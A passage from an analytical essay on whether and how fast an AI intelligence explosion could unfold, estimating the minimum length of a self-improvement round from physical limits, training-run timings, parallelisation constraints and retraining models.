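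METR's time horizon has a similar weakness. A model with an infinite horizon would never fail at the kinds of tasks in the test, however long. It might still be bad at learning new things or at original work, and another model might do the same tasks with far less compute. Unlimited computing efficiency wouldn't guarantee general ability either, since AI may stop improving at tasks where no program can check the answers.

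Taking logarithms doesn't create or remove an infinity of this kind, because a number that grows without limit has a logarithm that also grows without limit. People who disagree about whether to measure AI on an ordinary or a logarithmic scale would therefore agree on whether its growth was singular, though they could still disagree about whether it was faster than exponential.

### The phases Ord expects

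Ord thinks it quite plausible that each round would improve AI by about the same factor, while the rounds got shorter until they reached a minimum. An explosion would then go through these phases:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter. The growth rate keeps rising, so progress is faster than exponential.
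3. The rounds reach their minimum length. Progress is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. AI approaches a ceiling and its progress levels off.

As a simple example of the middle phases, suppose each round doubles the AI's capability, the first takes a year, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. With no minimum length, infinitely many rounds would fit into ten years. Now suppose no round can take less than a month. The rounds reach that minimum after about nine years and two months, when the AI is about 17 million times more capable than at the start. From then on, its capability doubles every month, or grows about 4,000-fold a year. At ten years, when its capability would have become infinite without the minimum, the AI is about nine billion times more capable than at the start.

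If each round added a fixed amount to capability instead of multiplying it, capability would grow linearly once the rounds reached their minimum length.

Ord lists several possible limits on an intelligence explosion. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best neural network may use compute far less efficiently than some other design would. Training data may lack the information an AI needs for certain skills. AI could also stall much earlier because of weaknesses in the system that started the process. Different explosions might therefore stop at very different levels, and one wouldn't necessarily end in something like omniscience.

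### What measurements of progress can't settle

In the ten-year example, the versions with and without a one-month minimum are identical for the first nine years, so no measurement of progress during that time could tell them apart. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the whole curve, local measurements cannot show whether a singular explosion is under way. Whether the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total depends on all the later rounds, which nobody has observed yet.

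The same applies to estimates of r. Ord counts a value above 1 as evidence for an explosion, but r may later fall, or rise from a value now below 1. Small errors also matter a lot when r is near 1. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a spread of values for r that matches Ho and Whitfill's interval for computer vision, 0.73 to 2.09. In the version of their model without a delay, r then has a 74% chance of exceeding 1. If it does, growth has a 50% chance of becoming infinite within about 17 months and a 7% chance of taking more than ten years to do so.

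Luck in research also makes the early signs hard to read. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every useful idea as it arrives, knows the starting rate exactly, and has to tell steady exponential growth from one particular rate of acceleration. If each idea improves software by 1%, the observer needs 130 ideas to keep the chance of error within 5%. Those ideas take about six and a half months to arrive, leaving roughly ten months before the model reaches infinity. If each idea doubles software quality, the observer needs only nine, but they take over 17 months and usually leave between one and three months. Real observers would know much less, since they see papers and AI model releases rather than useful ideas.

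Ord recommends measuring how long the rounds take, how quickly they are getting shorter, and how much further they could shrink. He suggests governments might require leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for pre-training and for the reinforcement learning that follows it. This data would help show whether rounds are approaching a minimum, though it would not settle the long-run shape of the curve either.

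### A steady tenfold speed-up

Growth can be dangerous without being singular, or even faster than exponential. Ord considers a case in which AI makes all AI research ten times faster, with no further speedup after that. The growth curve keeps the same shape, but a decade of progress at the human pace takes a year. Software that would otherwise have doubled every 4.5 months would double about every two weeks.

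Ord argues that AI capabilities would probably speed up more than safety research, decisions within companies, and society's understanding of what was happening. New models would also differ more from the ones they replaced, so people would have less chance to learn from the harm moderately powerful systems did before much more powerful ones appeared. Small leads between companies would become large. If progress were ten times faster, a company three months behind would lack advances that would have taken two and a half years at the old pace, which could let the leader take the whole market or gain a decisive advantage in some other way.

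## How short one round of improvement can be on real machines

The minimum length of a useful round depends partly on physics, but much more on today's chips and on how long it takes to test whether a change works. Ord's theorem doesn't establish this minimum.

### What physics allows

A computer can't switch from one state to another in no time at all. According to quantum mechanics, the switch takes a minimum time, which gets shorter as the available energy increases. In 2000, Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, used this fact to work out the most that any computer could do:

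operations per second = 2E ÷ πħ

Here E is the computer's energy and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. A kilogram of matter has about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules if all its mass counts as energy, which gives about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Splitting the energy among many small processors doesn't change the total, because each then works more slowly.

Real computers fall far short of this limit. They can't use the energy in the mass of their particles, and they use billions of electrons to store each bit so that they are reliable and easy to manufacture. A later paper, *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, lowers Lloyd's limit a thousandfold for parallel operations and a billionfold for sequential ones. For a more realistic design that stores bits in atomic nuclei, the limit is about 10³⁹ operations per second.

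Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, put the largest training run up to that time at roughly 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Even if each of these took a million elementary operations, a machine performing 10³⁹ elementary operations a second could finish the run in a ten-millionth of a second.

The speed of light sets a separate limit. Light crosses a 300-metre data centre in about a millionth of a second, so computers at opposite ends could exchange half a million messages and replies in one second.

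Neither limit prevents a machine from changing enormously within a second. But nobody knows how to build anything close to Lloyd's computer, and even a very fast machine has to find out which changes would make it better.

### From a token to a factory

A language model usually writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. To produce a token, the chips pass numbers through the model's layers in order. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified model, this takes 200 multiplications of large tables of numbers, one after another, at 9 microseconds each, including the delay in sending results between chips. A token then takes at least 1.8 milliseconds, though other kinds of chip, or methods that draft several tokens at once, can be faster.

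Models produce tokens more slowly when they carry out research. In the test that Chan and colleagues used to estimate the size of an AI workforce, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in up to eight hours, including time spent waiting for programs to run. That is one token about every 58 milliseconds if they took the full time. A code change of 100 tokens, which is only a few lines, would take about six seconds at this pace and 0.18 seconds at the faster one.

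Training is slower because every update of the weights uses millions of tokens. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph list the settings for Falcon-180B, a model from 2023 with 180 billion weights, and from these one can estimate how long an update took:

1. Each update used about 4.2 million tokens. Every token requires about six arithmetic operations per weight, two to calculate the model's output and four to work out how the weights should change. That makes about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations.
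2. The developers used 4,096 chips, each capable of about 312 trillion operations a second. Together they could perform about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ a second.
3. Dividing the first total by the second gives 3.5 seconds. If the chips achieved 40% of their top speed, an update took about nine seconds.

Later models used larger updates. Meta's technical report on Llama 3 405B (2024) gives updates of up to 16 million tokens on about 16,000 chips. Each chip achieved some 400 trillion operations a second, so the largest updates would have taken about 6 seconds. DeepSeek-V3, from the same year, used up to 63 million tokens per update on only 2,048 chips, and its developers' figures imply about 20 seconds for an update of that size. These models are old by 2026 standards, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph were already complaining in 2024 that leading companies had become too secretive for outsiders to study their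 methods properly.

One update changes a model only slightly. Longterm Wiki reports that Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model for about two months. At six seconds per update, that is nearly 900,000 updates.

Small experiments can be much shorter. Autoresearch, a program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, allows five minutes of training for each idea it tests. The original transformer took 12 hours to train on eight chips in 2017.

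Evaluating a new system can also take hours, because it has to attempt tasks that are long enough to be informative. Suppose a change raises a model's success rate from 50% to 55%. Developers would need to test each version on about 1,600 tasks to have a good chance of distinguishing the improvement from luck. With enough chips, they could run all the tasks at once, but the evaluation would still take as long as the longest task.

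Hardware takes longest, usually years. OpenAI's stock of computing hardware has been growing about 2.2-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about three years. Epoch AI also expects each tenfold increase in scale to add around a year to the time between planning new hardware and having it.

| Step | Approximate time | Basis |
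|---|---|---|
| Writing one token | 1.8 to 58 milliseconds | Delays assumed by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph; pace in the research test cited by Chan and colleagues |
| Writing a code change of 100 tokens | 0.18 to 6 seconds | The same two sources |
| One weight update of a large model | 3.5 to 20 seconds | Falcon-180B, Llama 3 405B and DeepSeek-V3 |
| A small training experiment | 5 minutes to 12 hours | Autoresearch and the original transformer |
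| One attempt at a research task in an evaluation | Up to 8 hours | Chan and colleagues |
| A full training run | 3 months or more | Chan and colleagues |
| A tenfold increase in a company's computing hardware | About 3 years | Epoch AI's growth rate for OpenAI |
| A new chip design in use, or a new factory | Years | Chan and colleagues |
| A successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography | Decades | Ord |

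### Why more chips help only up to a point

A company could try to shorten a training run by buying more chips. Each chip processes part of the text for an update, so with more chips, each update can cover more text and the company can make fewer updates. This works well only up to a limit called the critical batch size.

An update relies on a sample of text to estimate which way the weights should change. A larger sample gives a more reliable estimate, but once the direction is clear, extra text adds little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph quote a formula for this:

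benefit of one update = greatest possible benefit ÷ (1 + B ÷ b)

Here b is the number of tokens in the update, and B is the number at which the update gives half its maximum benefit. If a company starts at B and uses ten times as many tokens, the benefit rises from 50% of the maximum to 91%, which is only 1.8 times as much.

Better models can make use of more text per update, because it takes more text to find their remaining mistakes. If a training run uses a thousand times more compute, the useful amount of text per update grows about threefold by one estimate and tenfold by another.

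Some steps in an update must also run one after another, because each layer needs the output of the layer before it. In the model with 200 multiplications per token, an update takes 400, half to calculate the output and half to work back through the layers and adjust the weights. At 9 microseconds each, these take 3.6 milliseconds, however many chips the company has.

At 3.6 milliseconds per update, the shortest possible training run for a model with 400 billion weights would take about two hours. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 20 tokens of training text per weight and 4 million tokens per update, which means two million updates. Two hours is about a thousand times shorter than a three-month run, so companies could speed up training a lot before reaching the limit. But they would need a huge number of chips, and many of these would spend most of their time waiting for data. Cutting all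 the delays tenfold would reduce the minimum to 12 minutes. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that anything like present technology could cut the delays much further.

The speed of light matters more when so many steps depend on one another. This training run has 800 million multiplications in sequence. If a signal had to cross a 300-metre building before each one, the crossings alone would take over 13 minutes, even at the speed of light. For the run to finish in a second, signals could travel no more than about 37 centimetres per multiplication, so the machine would have to fit on a desk.

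These minimum times assume current training methods. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggest that training would need fewer steps in sequence if models were wider and had fewer layers, or if training methods could use more text per update. They don't know how far developers could take either change without making the models worse.

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that certain problems in mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and decision-making require long chains of dependent steps, which extra processors can't shorten efficiently. Such a chain can still finish quickly if each step is short. A million steps of one nanosecond each take a thousandth of a second.

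Research as a whole has a similar structure. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts research with ordinary production. A company that doubles its workers, machines and materials can make at least twice as many goods by doing everything twice. But two research teams that make the same discovery have achieved little more than one would have. Extra researchers help only if they can work on different useful tasks at the same time and then combine the results.

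His example is a factory where robots build robots. Even if every engineer alive joined the project, the factory would not be twice as productive ten minutes later. The engineers have to find improvements, implement them and test them, and they probably have to repeat this several times. A good enough simulator would let them test many changes at once, but somebody has to develop it first.

Trammell calls such tools parallelisation technology. He proposes that progress depends either on the amount of research effort or on the technology for using that effort in parallel, whichever is scarcer. He describes three possible results once AI does the research:

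- If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, an explosion happens as in the usual models.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, without making it keep rising.

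Nobody has measured which of these applies to AI research. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording when additional agents mostly repeat each other's work. He expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, since a new copy starts with everything the others know and needs no training. That could bring a large improvement at the start, but even a million copies would have to wait for an experiment to finish before using its result.

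Trying every possible design at once wouldn't solve the problem either. Trammell imagines a model with 10 trillion weights, each of which can take only two values. There are 2 to the power of 10 trillion such models, and just storing them all with today's technology would take a device far larger than the observable universe.

### Improving a model without retraining it

A system can avoid the months of a full training run by changing something smaller. The shortest rounds come from editing the scaffold, because the weights stay fixed and the new version can start work at once. Ord estimates that such rounds take seconds, but he expects them to run out of improvements quickly because the scaffold is only a small part of what makes AI good at research. In the *SIA* experiment, improvement from scaffold changes alone stalled. Seconds are also the minimum for a round, since writing a few lines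 of code takes up to six seconds by the estimate above, and running the new scaffold on even one long task can take hours.

Another option is to keep training the existing model. A single update takes seconds, and for a small model on many chips it could take milliseconds. But after 100 days of training, another second of the same training adds only about a nine-millionth to the total, so the model gains very little from it. Specialised training can do better on one skill, as it did in the *SIA* experiment. To gain that much from a single update, the system would need a far more efficient way of learning.

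AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for better programs. Its language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. DeepMind used it to speed up a key calculation in training its Gemini models by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The search took days instead of the weeks engineers might have needed. But the faster calculation helps AlphaEvolve improve itself only once it contributes to a better Gemini model, and DeepMind said that this full cycle takes months.

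Karpathy's autoresearch has a shorter cycle. An AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the result is better. Ord mentions it as an example of AI running experiments to improve AI. Karpathy reported that the agent tried about 700 changes in roughly two days and found about 20 that helped. Together, those 20 changes cut the time needed to train a somewhat larger model to a fixed standard by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. If the agent kept finding improvements at the same rate, training speed would double about every 12 days.

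This result is impressive for a small program, and the gains carried over to a larger model than the one tested. But most of the changes failed, and nothing in the loop improves the agent that chooses them. A full round of self-improvement would also require using the better training code to build a better agent.

| Loop | Length of one pass | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a scaffold | Seconds, plus time for testing | 36.5 percentage points over many passes in *SIA*, then a stall |
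| Continuing to train the same model | Seconds per update, plus time for testing | 20 points over many updates in *SIA* |
| Autoresearch | About 5 minutes | 11% less training time after about 700 passes |
| AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini | Days for the search, months until a better model results | 1% less training time |

In these examples, the short passes bring small gains or soon reach a limit, while the loop that produces a better general model takes months. Four examples can't establish a general rule, but they show that it is misleading to combine the length of the shortest pass with the gains from a whole training run.

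### Whether retraining would block an explosion

Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note, that an intelligence explosion could happen within a year even if training each new generation of AI takes three months at first. He says companies can use part of each improvement in software to make training shorter.

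Suppose software efficiency has to double five times before AI can improve software twice as fast. To double the overall pace, the company must also halve the time it spends on training. It can do that by using a sixth doubling to train an equally good model with half the compute, rather than to train a better one. The pace then doubles after six doublings, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining matters more if progress would otherwise speed up very quickly. If the pace would otherwise double after only one doubling in efficiency, retraining would raise the number needed to two.

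In this first calculation, training runs become shorter gradually as AI takes over the research. Davidson also modeled a case in which AI takes over while training still takes 100 days, and software then improves about ten times faster than it does today. He calculated how many months would pass before capability became infinite in the model. Infinite capability represents the point where real capability would reach some other limit.

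| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | First run lasts 100 days | First run lasts 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | Not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times longer here, but doesn't stop it. Davidson thinks an explosion in under ten months is unlikely if training still takes about three months when the explosion begins, unless AI can also improve a great deal without retraining. He finds it much more plausible if companies have already cut training runs to a month or less.

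His argument depends on training runs continuing to get shorter, and he warns that retraining could slow an explosion much more if companies can't divide the work among enough chips. The two-hour minimum shows where that problem might start. An algorithm that learns from half as much text needs half as many updates, which lowers the minimum too, but one that only speeds up each multiplication doesn't help once delays between chips take up most of the time. Runs could become about a thousand times shorter before this minimum mattered, so it is no obstacle to an explosion that takes months.

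Epoch AI found, based on 38 models, that the training time of leading language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects this growth to end around 2027, because runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. A company that starts later can use better algorithms and chips, and may overtake one that is still in the middle of a long run.

This reasoning also gives companies a motive to shorten their runs in an explosion. With algorithms improving threefold a year and the computing power that a dollar buys growing 1.35-fold, a simple calculation gives the best length for a run as

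1 year ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 8.6 months

which matches Epoch AI's central estimate. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the same formula would give about a month. Faster progress makes waiting more valuable and long runs more wasteful, so the three months in the table is not a fixed minimum.

### A designer that needs fewer experiments

Most of the longer times in the table come from learning by trial and error, but a much more intelligent designer might need fewer trials. It could work out from existing results which changes would succeed, and find a way to train a model with far less computation. People learn to reason from far less text than the trillions of tokens that companies use to train a large model, so there must be much more efficient ways to learn.

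A designer that already knew the right values for a model's weights could install them almost at once, without a training run. The H100, a widely used AI chip, can move about 3.35 trillion bytes a second to or from its main memory. If 1,000 of them shared a model with 400 billion weights, stored at one byte each, they could replace every weight in about an eighth of a millisecond.

*TasteVal* (2026) compares the experimental taste of AI systems, meaning their skill at choosing experiments, with that of human experts, and estimates how quickly it improves. Better taste yields more research progress from each unit of compute spent on experiments. The paper estimates that taste doubles with every gain of 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, whereas Daniel Kokotajlo had assumed about 8 points in the AI Futures Model. With the new figure, the share of simulations in which better taste alone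 keeps progress accelerating rises from 51% to 88%.

This strengthens the case for an explosion, though the 88% depends on the rest of the model being right. It is much weaker evidence for an explosion lasting seconds. Anthropic's recent models have gained 10 to 14 points a year on the index. At that pace, taste would double every 4 to 5.5 months, and the doubling time would have to shrink enormously to approach one second.

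Choosing better changes to test also saves only the time spent on experiments that would have failed. Autoresearch found about one useful change in every 35 it tried. If it picked only useful changes, it would need one trial for each, but that trial would still take five minutes. To go faster, the designer would have to use a much shorter test or be confident enough to skip testing. It could sometimes skip the test by proving that a change works, for example by showing that a faster program always gives the same answers as the old one. But nobody knows how to prove that a new training method will produce a more intelligent model.

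Trammell adds that AI could speed up research even without more copies. Each copy could develop better judgement, and developers could make the copies differ from one another more than human researchers do. At present the copies differ too little, so a large group may share the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

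Five minutes for an experiment or two hours for a training run may not be the minimum, since a much better designer might need less time or no experiments at all. But a machine that could design its successor without experiments would already be far better at AI research than people are. The first rounds of improvement, which have to produce that machine, would still depend on something like today's methods.

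### Ten doublings in one second

If an AI doubles its capability ten times in one second, it ends up 1,024 times more capable, and each round of doubling lasts 0.1 seconds on average. In that time the system must find an improvement, build it in and start work as the improved version.

In a 0.1-second round, a model can write about 55 tokens, or a couple of sentences, at the faster pace in the table, but only one token at the pace in the research test. A weight update on the scale of Falcon-180B takes 35 times as long as the round, and one like DeepSeek-V3's takes 200 times as long. With unlimited chips and 3.6 milliseconds per update, the system could make 27 of the two million updates in the training run described above. One of autoresearch's five-minute experiments lasts as long as 3,000 of these rounds, and a three-month training run lasts as long as nearly 80 million.

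Running a million copies of the model wouldn't help much. Together they could write 55 million tokens in the 0.1-second round, but each would write only 55, and they would have no time to compare results. At 1.8 milliseconds per token, a model writes only a hundred to two hundred times faster than people speak. A mind that ran a million times faster than a person's could do more than a day's human thinking in the same round.

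The rounds could differ in length. If each took half as long as the one before, the first could last half a second, but the tenth would have to finish in about a millisecond, which is less time than it takes to generate one token even at the faster pace.

A machine could become 1,024 times more capable within a second if it had already prepared all ten improvements. Loading ten complete sets of new weights would take little more than a millisecond on the 1,000 chips in the earlier example. People watching would see a sudden jump, but finding and testing the improvements might have taken months.
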